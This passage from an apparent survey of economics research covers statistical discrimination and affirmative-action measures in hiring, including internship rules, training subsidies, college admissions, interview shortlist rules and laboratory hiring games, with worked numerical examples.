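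The firms that take interns bear the burden, because they have to fill half of their places from a group in which each intern is 50% likely to be qualified, compared with 70% in the other group. The gains go mostly to permanent employers and later cohorts. Hu accepted this criticism at the talk and suggested spreading the burden, for example with public subsidies that lower the cost of investing, though the paper does not analyse them. A public employment service could also share the work. *Modelling the long-term fairness dynamics of data-driven targeted help on job seekers* (2022) models one that uses regularly updated data to decide whom to help, and focuses on the trade-offs between long-term aims. Hu also said that the internship model did not yet show how long convergence would take or how much output firms would lose on the way.

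### Does nobody lose?

Hu and Chen's second theorem is that the equal outcome is a Pareto improvement on the unequal outcomes that firms reach without the rule. In the example, if 60% of each group's interns are qualified in the long run, 9.6 of every 100 members of each group are interns who make a high effort and go on to permanent skilled jobs. Under one standard, the figures were 9.6 for group A and 8.4 for group B, so group B gains 1.2 permanent jobs per 100 members and group A loses none. The 10 members of group A who no longer get internships ranked 21st to 30th in their group, and none of them would have made enough effort to be hired permanently.

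The theorem requires demand for skilled workers to be unsaturated, which in the model means that the wage is at its maximum and firms would still hire more good workers if they could find them. Without this condition, group B's extra workers compete with group A's. If there were only the 18 permanent jobs that firms filled before, equal groups would get 9 each, and group A would lose 0.6 per 100 members. If firms instead hired everyone at a lower wage, all of group A's skilled workers would earn less. The 2017 version overstated the result by claiming a Pareto improvement under "weak conditions". Everyone benefits mainly in a labour shortage, and entry-level shortages vary by occupation and year.

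The condition also raises the question of why firms that want more workers do not offer higher wages. Hu and Chen answer that a higher wage might attract less able applicants, or that firms might have agreed with each other to hold pay down.

Even in a shortage, the theorem covers only permanent jobs. Whether the 10 displaced members of group A lose anything depends on whether interns earn a wage premium. According to Hu's talk notes, workers hired by a firm earn one, and the paper describes interns as holding skilled positions. If interns earn the premium, the displaced workers lose it, and most of them lose more than they save by not investing. If interns earn nothing extra, these workers were investing in the hope of a permanent job they would never get, so keeping them out saves them money. The theorem would then hold, but partly because the rule spares some people a bad investment.

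Some members of group A who keep their internships lose too. Under one standard, the requirement is the highest that the group's 30th-ranked member is willing to meet, and under the rule it rises to the highest that the 20th-ranked member is willing to meet. The 20th-ranked member gets an internship and no permanent job either way, but under the rule, meeting the requirement uses up the internship's whole value.

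These losses are probably small compared with the gains. If an internship is worth one year of the skilled premium and a permanent job is worth ten, group B gains 22 years of premium per 100 members, 10 from internships and 12 from permanent jobs, while group A loses 10. A government could reasonably choose that outcome, but it should expect some opposition and could not respond that nobody is worse off.

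### Second chances and foresight

In the model, failing at the first stage excludes a worker from skilled jobs for life, so the entry stage is more decisive than it is in many real careers. Under one standard, group B loses its 11th and 12th ablest members, who would have made good permanent workers if qualified but found the standard for interns too demanding. If they could get in later, through another employer or evening study, more of them would count towards their group's reputation. The gap would then be smaller to begin with, and a rule for internships would achieve less. Exclusion for life seems a fair approximation for professions that recruit almost entirely from their own trainees.

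Workers in the model also do not foresee wage changes, so they compare the cost of investing with today's wage. Kim and Loury (2018), in *Collective Reputation and the Dynamics of Statistical Discrimination*, study workers who do look ahead, in a version of Coate and Loury's model where old workers gradually retire and new ones replace them. In that version, reputation affects whether employers accept a group's unclear test results, but it does not affect costs. Since employers cannot tell new workers from old ones, new workers inherit the reputation of their elders.

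Such workers may invest while employers still reject their unclear results, if they expect better treatment soon enough. Take the earlier example with three test results, in which group B is stuck at 32% qualified and employers need 40%, and assume that careers last 40 years on average. By Kim and Loury's formula, optimism alone can get the group out of this state if its members discount the future at less than 5% a year. At 8% they are in what Kim and Loury call a reputation trap, where even if everyone in the group is optimistic, employers would change their minds too late to make investing now worthwhile.

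A government can get such a group out of the trap by making employers accept some of its unclear results until 40% of the group is qualified. At a discount rate of 8%, employers would have to accept just over 7% of these results. If they accepted only 5%, the qualified share would rise to 33.6% and stay there. If workers judged only by current treatment, employers would have to accept 25%.

A temporary measure is therefore more powerful when workers look ahead, but only if they believe that it will succeed. If they expect employers to go back to rejecting them, accepting 7% leaves the group at about 34%. The same is probably true of a rule for internships, which gives young people no reason to invest if they expect the government to drop it before they apply.

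## Theory: training subsidies and school admissions before hiring

A representation rule puts the burden on firms. A government can instead subsidize training, or a college can change whom it admits and what it reports about its students. Employers can still hire as they like, so these measures work only if they change workers' skills, or the evidence about those skills, enough to affect whom employers want to hire.

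### Paying for preparation

Coate and Loury's subsidies depend on who gets the good job, whereas a training subsidy pays people for preparing, whether or not they get it. In the example with three test results, a payment of 0.08 towards each investor's costs raises the share of group B that invests from 32% to 40%, the threshold at which employers accept its members with unclear results. A slightly larger payment leads employers to relax their standard, after which the payments can end. The 0.08 payment costs 3.2 per 100 group members, the same as the smallest effective bonus for getting the good job.

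Where employers hire nobody from the group, a bonus for getting a job gives people no reason to prepare, but those whose costs are fully covered by a training subsidy will still do so. The subsidy's disadvantage is that the government has to know who has really prepared, and it can usually see only who finished a course.

*Inequality's Economic and Social Roots* (2025), a review of research on social networks, argues more pessimistically that a group facing statistical discrimination cannot escape it even with the resources to invest, because employers still think its members are less productive. In the example, this is true of a subsidy of 0.07, which raises investment only to 39%. But the general claim seems too strong, because employers in Coate and Loury's model revise their beliefs when workers' behavior changes. It would hold for a subsidy of any size if employers had stopped considering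 the group altogether.

Training subsidies may also affect how carefully employers assess people. *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* lists subsidies for general skills among the ways to make assessment more intensive. In that model, correcting assessors' wrong beliefs about a group's ability also reduces the distortion in that group's effort.

### One hiring rule for groups with different records

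Equally qualified people from different groups can have different records. Referees may describe competent men and women in different words, and richer students can afford more extracurricular activities. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) adds such differences to Coate and Loury's model. An employer uses one algorithm to judge all applicants and updates it for each cohort to maximise profit. As before, people invest if the value of the job, multiplied by the increase in their chance of being accepted, at least equals their cost of investing. If one rule can identify exactly who is qualified in both groups, there is only one equilibrium in which anybody invests, and in it both groups invest as much as the job's value justifies.

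The outcome is different if each group has a perfect rule but the rules differ. Suppose the groups are the same size, the job is worth 0.8, costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a rule that is perfect for one group misjudges a quarter of the other. The employer gains 2 from a qualified hire and loses 1 from an unqualified one.

| Rule | Group A invests | Group B invests | Employer's gain per 200 applicants, half from each group |
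|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to group A | 80% | 40% | 205 |
| Fitted to group B | 40% | 80% | 205 |
| Compromise | 60% | 60% | 200 |
| Separate rule for each group | 80% | 80% | 320 |

When the employer applies a single rule to both groups, both unequal outcomes are stable and the equal one is not. If slightly more of group A than of group B happens to be qualified, the employer earns more by fitting the rule to group A, which encourages members of group A to become qualified and discourages members of group B. A lasting gap opens even though the groups have the same costs and ability and the employer ignores group membership.

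This depends on the employer gaining more from a qualified hire than it loses from an unqualified one. If the loss is larger, the employer fits the rule to whichever group is less qualified at the time. That group then overtakes the other, the employer switches again, and the groups keep alternating between 80% and 40%.

Separate rules for each group solve the problem in this example. Nobody has to pay for them, because the employer gains more than anyone. They would have to be permanent because the groups' records continue to differ, and the law might not allow an employer to use group membership this way.

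However, separate rules can harm a group if the employer cannot assess its members accurately. In the three-result example, a single rule leads 64% of each group to invest as long as group B is not too large. If the employer is allowed to use separate rules when only 32% of group B is qualified, that share will stay at 32%.

Liu and colleagues found the same risk in simulations based on about 300,000 American credit scores. The simulations assumed that people choose whether to become able to repay a loan. When the costs of doing so were evenly spread, separate rules for each group raised investment among white and Asian borrowers and lowered it among Black and Hispanic borrowers, by less than three percentage points. When the researchers chose cost distributions that gave one group several equilibria, the effect could be drastic, and whether investment rose or fell depended on how many people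 were qualified at the start. Because people's responses to the rules are assumed, the simulations show only that such harm is possible.

### Which subsidies move a group to a better equilibrium?

Liu and colleagues also study subsidies that lower a group's cost of investing. If the employer can assess people almost perfectly, lower costs raise the share who invest from almost any starting point. But each cost level then has essentially one outcome, so when the subsidy ends, the share falls back to its earlier level.

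The effect of a temporary subsidy is harder to control when both groups face a shared rule that fits one of them better. Suppose the rule in the table is fitted to group A, and 40% of group B invests. A subsidy of 0.1 raises this to 50%, but the employer has no reason to change the rule. Only a subsidy above 0.4 would get more than 80% of group B to invest. The employer would then fit the rule to group B, and group A's investment would fall to 40%. If the subsidy then ended, group B would stay at 80% and group A at 40%, reversing the original gap.

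If group B's costs are much higher to begin with, the only stable outcome favours group A. A subsidy can make an outcome that favours group B possible, but that outcome is stable only while the subsidy continues.

Where assessment is poor even within a group, Liu and colleagues prove that lower costs always create an equilibrium with more investment than before, but not that the group will reach it. In their simulations, moderate subsidies for the Black group worked, but large ones reduced investment in other groups. Once the subsidy had cut the Black group's average cost from 0.6 to below 0.35, further subsidy lowered its own final investment rate. At 0.30, with separate rules, the group's rate cycled instead of settling. The likely reason is that an employer who thinks nearly everyone is qualified accepts nearly everyone, which leaves the next cohort with little reason to prepare.

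The analysis leaves out who funds the subsidy, which matters when choosing between a short subsidy that moves a group to a new equilibrium and a permanent one that offsets higher costs.

### What a college place and a grade tell an employer

A college can change what employers know about applicants without changing the applicants. Kannan, Roth and Ziani (2018), in *Downstream Effects of Affirmative Action*, study this effect alone. In their model, skills are fixed before anyone applies, and they may be distributed differently in the two groups. Nobody invests, and the college teaches nothing. It only selects and certifies:

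1. Each applicant takes an entrance exam. The score is the applicant's skill plus a random error.
2. The college admits everyone above a threshold, which may differ between the groups.
3. Each student gets a grade, which is the student's skill plus another random error. The college decides how precise grades are, and it can withhold them.
4. An employer who knows all of this, including the distribution of skill in each group, hires graduates whose expected skill is at least the cost of hiring them.

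Kannan and colleagues consider two goals. One is equal opportunity, meaning that equally skilled people have the same chance of being both admitted and hired, whatever their group. The other is that the employer has no reason to consider a graduate's group. Neither goal concerns how many people from each group get jobs.

Admitting everyone above the same threshold can fail on both counts. Suppose skill averages 0 in group A and −0.5 in group B, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, and the exam's error also has a standard deviation of 1. The employer wants an expected skill of at least 1, and the college withholds grades.

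| | Common threshold of 1.3 | Common threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average skill of graduates, group A | 1.03 | 1.32 |
| Average skill of graduates, group B | 0.74 | 1.03 |
| Share of group A admitted / hired | 18% / 18% | 8% / 8% |
| Share of group B admitted / hired | 10% / 0% | 4% / 4% |

With the lower threshold, the employer hires every graduate from group A and none from group B. With the higher one, it hires every graduate, so hiring depends only on the exam, and equally skilled people have the same chance of being hired whichever group they belong to. Kannan and colleagues prove that a high enough common threshold without grades always meets both goals, even if the college knows only a range for the employer's hiring cost.

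The main losers are the members of group A who scored between 1.3 and 2. The employer gains because the college now does more of the selection. But the solution works only for very selective colleges. Kannan and colleagues point out that withholding grades seems to be limited to the top MBA programmes.

Colleges that report informative grades can achieve much less. A college that knows the exact hiring cost can choose admission thresholds that lead the employer to require the same grade from both groups, but it has to be stricter with the group whose average is lower, which is the reverse of affirmative action. In the example, suppose grades are as precise as the exam and the college admits the half of group A who score above 0. For the employer to require the same grade from both groups, about 1.65, the college must admit only the 14% of group B who score above about 1.0. Someone with a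 skill of 1 then gets through both stages 22% of the time in group A and 13% of the time in group B.

Even this result fails when hiring costs vary. With the same thresholds, an employer whose hiring cost is 1.5 requires a grade of about 2.8 from group A and 2.9 from group B. One whose cost is 0.5 requires about 0.44 from group A and 0.32 from group B. Kannan and colleagues prove that no pair of thresholds leads all employers across a range of hiring costs to ignore group membership. That would require admitted students from both groups to have identical distributions of skill, and selection by an imperfect exam cannot make two different distributions identical. Over a range of costs, equal opportunity is also impossible unless the college admits nobody. They conjecture that it is impossible even for a single known cost.

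Because skills are fixed, the difference that makes the college's policy necessary never shrinks, so the college can never stop using it. In Coate and Loury's model, by contrast, a generation that sees better prospects may prepare more. Real admissions policies probably have both effects. A lower threshold for group B immediately gives employers a reason to require higher grades from its graduates, while any encouragement to younger members takes years to show.

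The results also assume that the exam is unbiased and that employers know the true distribution of skill in each group. If employers underrate group B, withholding grades leaves them relying on that mistake. *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination* shows that better information raises an underrated group's average pay by matching workers to more suitable tasks and by giving employers less reason to rely on their wrong belief. For an overrated group, the second effect lowers pay. To tell whether publishing grades would help group B, a college would therefore need to know whether employers' low opinion of the group is accurate.

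Opening more college places has a similar problem. In *Degrees of Devaluation* (2026), a model of college expansion in India, an employer pays each graduate a weighted average of their group's expected ability and their own individual signal. The weight on the group is

λ = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

where σ² is the variance of the error in the individual signal and τ² is the variance of ability. Suppose τ² is 1 and σ² is 0.25 for group A and 1 for group B, whose individual signals are less reliable. The weights are then 0.2 and 0.5. If expansion lowers the average ability of graduates by one unit in both groups, a graduate whose own signal is unchanged loses 0.2 in pay if they are from group A and 0.5 if they are from group B. The newcomers may gain from expansion, but some of the cost falls on members of group B who would have gone to college anyway.

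### When firms pay for the training

Firms often pay for training themselves, and they train people less if they expect them to leave. *On Gender Gaps and Self-Fulfilling Expectations* (Dolado, García-Peñalosa and de la Rica, 2013) shows how this can produce a pay gap between men and women who start out identical. In the model, a firm trains a worker and sets the wage at half of what the trained worker can produce. Workers then form couples and divide the housework, knowing their wages. When a household emergency follows, a worker quits if the burden of their share outweighs the wage.

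If firms expect women to do more housework than men, they expect more women to quit, so they train women less and pay them less. Couples then have a reason to give women more of the housework. Suppose output rises with the fourth root of training and firms expect women to do 60% of the housework. Firms will then spend 2.25 times as much on training men as on training women, and pay men 22% more. There can also be an equilibrium with equal pay and an even split of housework.

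Dolado and colleagues find that a law requiring equal training would leave only the equal equilibrium. Once couples shared housework evenly, firms would have no reason to treat men and women differently, so the law could end. Men would lose some training and pay, while competition would keep firms' expected profits at zero with or without the law. Households would be better off under equality if productivity were high enough, but otherwise they might do better by specialising. The law would also be hard to enforce, because outsiders cannot easily judge the quality of training.

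They then conclude that a wage subsidy for women alone would widen the gap. They explain that it would make women's jobs more secure, so couples would be freer to protect the man's job by giving him less housework. An equal subsidy for men and women, funded by a tax on firms' training, would narrow the gap if the subsidy were not too large.

Both subsidy results are doubtful because they describe how the unequal equilibrium moves, and in these equations that equilibrium is unstable if firms and couples adjust to each other in turn. If firms expect women to do slightly less housework than in the equilibrium, they train women more, couples shift still more housework to men, and the division moves towards equality. A subsidy for women would start this process, because at any given wages it leads couples to give women less housework. By the same reasoning, the equal subsidy could widen the gap.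 This problem does not affect the case for equal training, because the equal equilibrium is stable whenever the unequal one exists.

Dolado and colleagues also examined 2,915 Spanish couples in which both partners worked full time in 2002–03. Women did 80% of the housework on average, and somewhat less in richer regions, as the model predicts. The survey had no information on training, so they could not test the mechanism.

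### The first job as training

A first job trains the worker, which benefits later employers. *How much work experience do you need to get your first job?* (Adhikari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2023) studies this in a job-search model fitted to US data. A firm that hires someone without experience pays a training cost of about 16% of an experienced worker's output for as long as the worker stays. Later employers avoid this cost, so firms choose experienced applicants first. New entrants who stay unemployed risk a permanent loss of skill, which is worth about 6% of an experienced worker's output and occurs after six months on average.

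Adhikari and colleagues compare four policies:

- a ban on ranking applicants by type, so that everyone has the same chance of a job;
- subsidies that cover the full cost of hiring less productive workers;
- internships, for which the government sets entrants' pay and firms do not rank applicants;
- a subsidy 5% above the training cost, which leads firms to prefer new entrants to everyone else.

| | Ban on ranking | Subsidies | Internships | Entrants first |
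|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, less recruitment costs | +0.58% | +0.52% | +0.62% | +1.51% |
| Unemployment rate (5.8% without a policy) | 6.0% | 6.4% | 5.2% | 6.3% |
| New entrants' job-finding rate | +89% | +75% | +116% | +375% |
| New entrants' pay | +14% | +45% | −3% | +50% |
| Job-finding rate of experienced workers with no skill loss | −32% | −37% | −22% | −38% |

The policies raise output mainly because fewer people lose skills while they wait for a first job. Under the ban, firms pay for training, so they create fewer jobs. The subsidies shift the cost to a flat tax on all firms, equal to 1.95% of average output per job, which discourages job creation further. Internships do slightly better than either, but only at the right wage. If the wage is too low, firms spend too much on recruitment and training, and if it is too high, they create too few jobs.

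Putting entrants first comes very close to the best result a planner could achieve in the model, a gain of 1.52%. However, every other type of worker loses. That includes people who have never worked and have already lost skills, whose chance of finding a job falls by 8%.

Each of these policies works only while it is in place. Firms are not mistaken about entrants, so the policies don't need to change their beliefs. Each new cohort needs training, and firms would go back to preferring experienced workers as soon as the payments or the ban stopped. The figures also compare only long-run outcomes. They leave out the transition, when workers who already have experience would lose out without having benefited as entrants.

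The size of the gains is uncertain too. The model produces a 35% pay gap between experienced and inexperienced new hires, compared with 12% in the data. Real hiring subsidies may also change firms' choices less than the model implies. According to research reported in *Screening Workers with Affirmative Action* (2026), about 96% of the hires subsidised by a US tax credit would have happened anyway.

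The model does not distinguish between groups, but its policies would affect a gap between groups A and B. If employers give group B fewer first jobs, more of its members are inexperienced, so a subsidy for entrants would favour group B even if eligibility did not depend on group membership. The version that puts new entrants first would miss the members of group B who have waited longest, because it ranks entrants who have lost skills last.

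## Theory: interview shortlists and screening when skills are fixed

Interview shortlist rules are the mildest early-stage intervention, since they give nobody a job, a place or a payment. They are popular partly because US law prohibits hiring quotas. In 2023, 56% of S&P 500 companies reported having a shortlist rule for senior posts.

A shortlist rule's effect on who gets hired depends on what happens at the next stage. The simplest models assume that skills are fixed and that the employer has no prejudice. In these models, any gap that remains under the rule comes from the selection process.

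### A shortlist rule undone at the next stage

This example adapts a model from *Hiring with Algorithmic Fairness Constraints* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2023). Seven men and three women of equal average ability apply for one job. An algorithm shortlists two people and a manager hires one of them. The firm requires the algorithm to shortlist the best man and the best woman.

Suppose the algorithm and the manager both rank applicants by years of experience. The woman gets the job only if she has more experience than the most experienced man, so the most experienced of all ten applicants must be a woman. That happens 30% of the time, as often as a woman would get the job without the rule.

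Now suppose the manager goes by college grades, and grades are unrelated to experience. The two people on the shortlist are then equally likely to have the better grades, so the woman gets the job 50% of the time. If θ measures the overlap between the two judgements, from 0 for none to 1 for complete, her chance in this example is

0.5 − 0.125θ − 0.075θ²

With an overlap of 0.5, it is 42%. With 70 men and 30 women, it would be 45%, because the best of the 30 women and the best of the 70 men are both close to the top of the range.

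The manager applied one standard to everybody, but an investigator who saw that women made up half of the shortlists and 30% of the hires would probably suspect the manager of discrimination.

### Estimates from eight technology firms

Parasurama and Ipeirotis estimated the overlap from eight US technology firms' records of 799,000 applicants for 3,608 jobs. On average, each job had 233 applicants, of whom 36 passed the screening, 7 passed the first interview and 2 got offers. They trained one model to predict from a résumé whether the firm's screeners would pass a candidate, and another to predict whether the hiring manager would. They then compared how the two models ranked the same applicants.

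In the current version of the work, *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025), the average correlation between the rankings is 0.43. It is 0.35 in legal and public relations jobs, 0.45 in engineering and 0.49 in finance, probably because a résumé shows technical skills more clearly than social ones. None of the firms had a rule requiring equal numbers of men and women on shortlists, so Parasurama and Ipeirotis simulated one for jobs where most applicants were men:

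| Share of women among | Applicants | Shortlist under the rule | Those who pass the first interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| All such jobs | 31% | 50% | 41% |
| Engineering and technical | 23% | 50% | 36% |
| Finance and accounting | 35% | 50% | 45% |
| Customer service | 38% | 50% | 47% |

Parasurama and Ipeirotis stress that the rule works least well in technical fields, where women are scarcest. It closes about half the gap to parity in engineering, compared with three quarters in customer service. But engineering also has the largest gain, at 13 percentage points.

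These estimates assume that men and women are equally good and that managers are unbiased. The 2023 version includes a simulation without those assumptions, in which the two trained models made the decisions. Women were 37% of finalists without the rule and 42% with it, so the gain was about half as large. But both models saw only résumés, whereas a real manager also learns from the interview, so the true overlap may be smaller. That would make the rule more effective.

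The overlap is partly under a firm's control. An algorithm trained to imitate the manager's past decisions maximises it and so weakens the rule. Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose an algorithm that shortlists equal numbers of men and women, chosen so that the manager's predicted scores for the two groups are as close as possible. In their simulations, it led to more women being hired than any of six alternatives did, with little loss of quality. However, they had no data on job performance, so they generated the quality scores artificially.

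A representation rule, which would shortlist women in proportion to their share of applicants, did worse than no rule. Women in these firms already passed screening at a higher rate than men, and proportional shortlists removed that advantage.

### Scarce interviews and uneven information

In the example with ten applicants, the rule works poorly because fewer women apply. *Why the Rooney Rule Fumbles* (Farajollahzadeh, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows that equal numbers of interviews can lead to unequal numbers of jobs even when the groups are the same size. The explanation depends on interviews being scarce, which is realistic. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) describes a firm that rejects 95% of applicants on their résumés because interviews take employees away from other work.

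In the model, a firm sees a score for each candidate, based on things like experience and test results. It chooses whom to interview, learns each interviewee's exact value to the firm, and hires the best. Value is the score plus a part that only the interview reveals:

v = a + e

The spread of v is the same in both groups, but the score a accounts for more of it in group A, and the interview component e accounts for more of it in group B. As in Phelps's model, the groups differ only in how much employers can tell from the available information. The firm knows about this difference and allows for it. Farajollahzadeh and colleagues cite evidence of such differences, for example that SAT scores predict more about students from richer families.

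In their illustrative example, the score explains 60% of the variation in value in group A and 40% in group B, there are jobs for 1% of candidates, and the firm can hold three interviews per job. A candidate from group A whose value is 2.5 standard deviations above average has a 56% chance of an interview, while an equally valuable candidate from group B has a 33% chance. An interview would reveal the second candidate's value, but most such candidates never get one. Requiring equal numbers of interviews for the two groups only changes these chances to 54% and 35%.

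| | 3 interviews per job, no rule | 3 interviews per job, at least half for group B | 8 interviews per job, with or without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B's share of interviews | 45% | 50% | 56% |
| Group B's share of jobs | 37% | 40% | 45% |

With eight interviews per job, the firm can take more chances on people whose scores are not very informative. It chooses to interview more people from group B than from group A, so the rule has no effect, yet group B still gets fewer jobs. Farajollahzadeh and colleagues prove that equal interview numbers always leave group B with fewer jobs unless the firm interviews everybody. In this example, increasing the number of interviews helps group B more than the rule does.

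The rule also redistributes chances within each group. With three interviews per job, it takes interviews from borderline members of group A, who had about a 22% chance of being hired, and gives them to borderline members of group B, whose chance is about 17%. The interviewees are therefore slightly weaker, and the firm lowers its hiring standard to fill its jobs. Strong candidates from both groups benefit from the lower standard, and borderline members of group B also gain, while borderline members of group A lose.

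Farajollahzadeh and colleagues offer this as one reason why the Rooney Rule has achieved little in American football. According to analyses they cite, about one in three interviews by National Football League teams between 2015 and 2022 was with a Black candidate, but Black candidates filled only 8 of 56 vacancies. A Black interviewee was about a third as likely to be hired as another interviewee. In the example with equal interviews, an interviewee from group B is about two thirds as likely to be hired as one from group A, so uneven information is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the football figures. The model also assumes that every interview is genuine, but the coach Brian Flores alleged in a lawsuit that a team interviewed him for a job that was never open to him.

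### When only the top firm adopts the rule

Farajollahzadeh and colleagues then add a second firm that every candidate likes less than the first. Both firms see the same scores and choose interviewees at the same time, but each makes its own judgement in the interview. The second firm may not interview candidates with outstanding scores, because the first firm will probably hire them. It concentrates on those it has a realistic chance of hiring.

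If the top firm alone adopts the rule, it interviews more borderline members of group B and fewer borderline members of group A. The lower firm then faces more competition for those group B candidates and less for those group A candidates, so it replaces some of the former with some of the latter. Farajollahzadeh and colleagues prove that the lower firm hires fewer members of group B when each firm can interview only as many people as it can hire and both numbers are small. In some of their simulations with more interviews, the lower firm's reduction outweighs the top firm's increase, so group B gets fewer jobs overall.

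Some borderline members of group B are worse off. They exchange an interview at the lower firm for one at the top firm, where they face stronger rivals, so they are less likely to get any job. Those who value the top firm's job much more highly might prefer the exchange, though. Some borderline members of group A make the opposite exchange, and their chance of getting a job rises. Candidates in either group whom only the top firm interviews still gain.

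The assumption that firms see the same scores is plausible where they buy screening software from the same company. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies 4 million applications screened by one vendor's algorithms. Among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, which is more than chance would produce. Partial adoption is also realistic. At most 175 of the 264 large US law firms, and 65 of about 168,000 smaller ones, were certified in 2023 under the Mansfield Rule, which requires firms to consider a minimum share of candidates from underrepresented groups for leadership roles.

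### Biased evaluators and longer funnels

Other models are more favourable to shortlist rules, mainly because their employers make a mistake that the rule can correct. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2018), evaluators underrate everyone in one group by the same proportion. Requiring them to choose at least one member of that group can improve both the group's representation and the quality of those chosen. But if the bias is small or the group has few candidates, the rule may replace a stronger candidate with a weaker one.

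Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, consider a firm that does not know that its information is noisier for one group. For such a firm, a fairness rule at the first of two stages can improve the final hires. The firm in Farajollahzadeh and colleagues' model already allows for the noise, so a rule that changes its shortlist can only make its hires worse.

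*Soft Affirmative Action and Minority Recruitment* (Fershtman and Pavan, 2020) models an employer that repeatedly chooses between assessing a candidate it already has and looking for more. In this model, policies that raise the minority share of the candidate pool can have no effect or backfire if assessments of minority candidates are noisier, even without bias.

Kim, Long and Tong (2026), in *Fair Funnels*, combine two of these problems in a two-stage hiring process, where evaluators underrate a minority and also have noisier information about it. They find that intervening at the first stage is more effective than intervening at the second. Their firm has no limit on interviews or jobs and pays a fixed cost for each candidate, so adding one person to the shortlist need not push another off it. The first-stage intervention also leaves the final hiring standard unchanged, because the cost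 of hiring determines that standard. Their finding is consistent with the pessimistic result for scarce interviews, since the first stage may be the better place to intervene even if intervening there does not close the gap.

Small differences compound over a longer funnel. If qualified members of group A are 1.1 times as likely as qualified members of group B to pass each of three stages, they are 1.33 times as likely to pass all three. Bower, Niss and colleagues (2017) show in *Fair Pipelines* that a process may be unfair even if each stage meets a slightly relaxed standard of fairness. Blum, Stangl and Vakilian (2022) therefore design algorithms in *Multi Stage Screening* that aim for equal opportunity over the whole process instead of at each stage. Emelianov and colleagues describe related work showing that fairness at every stage leaves the employer worse off than fairness at the end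 alone, and that this difference is smaller the later the employer learns which group a candidate belongs to.

### What fixed skills leave out

In the models of scarce interviews and algorithmic shortlists, a shortlist rule does not change candidates' abilities, and the employer learns nothing that would change its next shortlist. Under these assumptions, the employer would return to its old choices the year after the rule ended, so these models cannot show whether a temporary rule could have a permanent effect.

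If candidates could invest in skills, the original gap could be larger. In the example with three interviews per job, a very able member of group B is much less likely to get an interview than an equally able member of group A, so members of group B have less reason to acquire skills. An interview rule would reduce this disadvantage slightly and, like a rule for internships, carries less risk of a patronising equilibrium than a quota on jobs. But group B's candidates could then get interviews with lower scores, so they might put less effort into the qualifications that raise scores. The net effect on preparation is unclear.

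Leaving out learning about groups probably biases the models against the Rooney Rule. In Farajollahzadeh and colleagues' model, the firm already knows the true distribution of ability in each group, so an interview teaches it only about the person interviewed. In Komiyama and Noda's model, the rule helps because firms learn about the group from the extra hires. Parasurama and Ipeirotis describe a model by Celis and colleagues in which the rule gradually reduces evaluators' bias, faster if there are many candidates for each place on the shortlist. A shortlist rule is not enough to learn about people an algorithm rejects. HR Dive reports a recommendation to regularly let a random subset of applicants through the first stage and see how they do.

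Managers could also draw the wrong conclusions about women from a shortlist rule. Parasurama and Ipeirotis assume that managers judge candidates the same way before and after the rule, but they point to research in which people regarded those hired under affirmative action as less competent. A manager who reacts like that might rate every woman on a balanced shortlist lower, including those who would have been on it anyway.

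These omissions matter most when someone evaluates a rule after a year or two. The fixed-skill models predict little change in hiring over that period, but hiring would also change little if employers' beliefs and workers' preparation had only begun to respond. A more informative test would be whether, once the rule no longer requires it, employers shortlist more of group B than they did before the rule.

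## Laboratory experiments on hiring games

Economists and psychologists have studied what people do when theory allows more than one outcome by paying volunteers to play simplified hiring games. Most of these games have a single hiring stage, last an hour or two, and use colours in place of race or sex.

### A gap that outlives its cause

Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021), in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, tested whether a temporary subsidy to employers can end a self-fulfilling gap. They ran 15 sessions with 268 participants at the University of California, Irvine. Each participant was a firm, a green worker or a purple worker for the whole session. In every round, a computer paired workers and firms at random. The worker decided whether to invest, and the firm decided at the same time whether to hire. The firm knew the worker's colour but had no test result,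 unlike employers in Coate and Loury's model.

The payoffs below are in tokens worth one cent each, and they apply when investing costs the worker 200.

| | Firm hires | Firm does not hire |
|---|---|---|
| Worker invests | Worker 1,600, firm 1,600 | Worker 800, firm 1,200 |
| Worker does not invest | Worker 1,400, firm 400 | Worker 1,200, firm 1,200 |

Investing benefits the worker only if the firm hires, and hiring benefits the firm only if the worker has invested. The game has a good equilibrium in which both happen and a bad one in which neither does. It makes sense for either side to do its part in the good equilibrium only if the other is at least two thirds likely to do the same.

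Each session had four stages:

1. For ten rounds, investing cost purple workers 600 tokens and green workers 200. At 600, a purple worker loses by investing whatever the firm does.
2. For ten rounds, investing cost everyone 200.
3. Firms received a subsidy for each purple worker they hired. It was 200 tokens for ten rounds in the ordinary version, 900 tokens for ten rounds in the large version, and 200 tokens for twenty rounds in the long version.
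4. For ten rounds, there was no subsidy.

Before each decision, participants saw the average investment and hiring rates for each colour since the start of the session. They also estimated how likely the other player was to invest or hire, and earned more for accurate estimates.

The gap persisted after the unequal costs ended. In the second stage, 86% of green workers and 61% of purple workers invested, and firms hired 87% of green workers and 57% of purple workers. In the last round of that stage, firms hired 79% of green workers and 43% of purple workers, so the gap was not closing. However, purple workers did not settle fully into the bad equilibrium, the theoretical extreme, since only 12% of them never invested in the second stage.

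### When the subsidy ends

The table shows the share of green and purple workers whom firms hired in each version. The first three rows cover all 15 sessions, and the last covers 12 of them.

| Green / purple workers hired | Ordinary subsidy | Large subsidy | Long subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs, before the subsidy | 89% / 52% | 90% / 54% | 83% / 63% |
| During the subsidy | 73% / 70% | 72% / 86% | 69% / 85% |
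| After the subsidy | 72% / 42% | 78% / 52% | 71% / 63% |
| After the subsidy, 12 sessions | 72% / 42% | 93% / 47% | 94% / 76% |

All three subsidies removed the hiring gap while they lasted. After the ordinary and large subsidies ended, firms hired purple workers no more often than before. The result for the large subsidy is surprising because 900 tokens made hiring a purple worker profitable even if the worker had not invested. The large subsidy gave firms as strong an incentive as the unequal costs had given purple workers, and for just as long, but only the unequal costs had an effect that continued after they ended.

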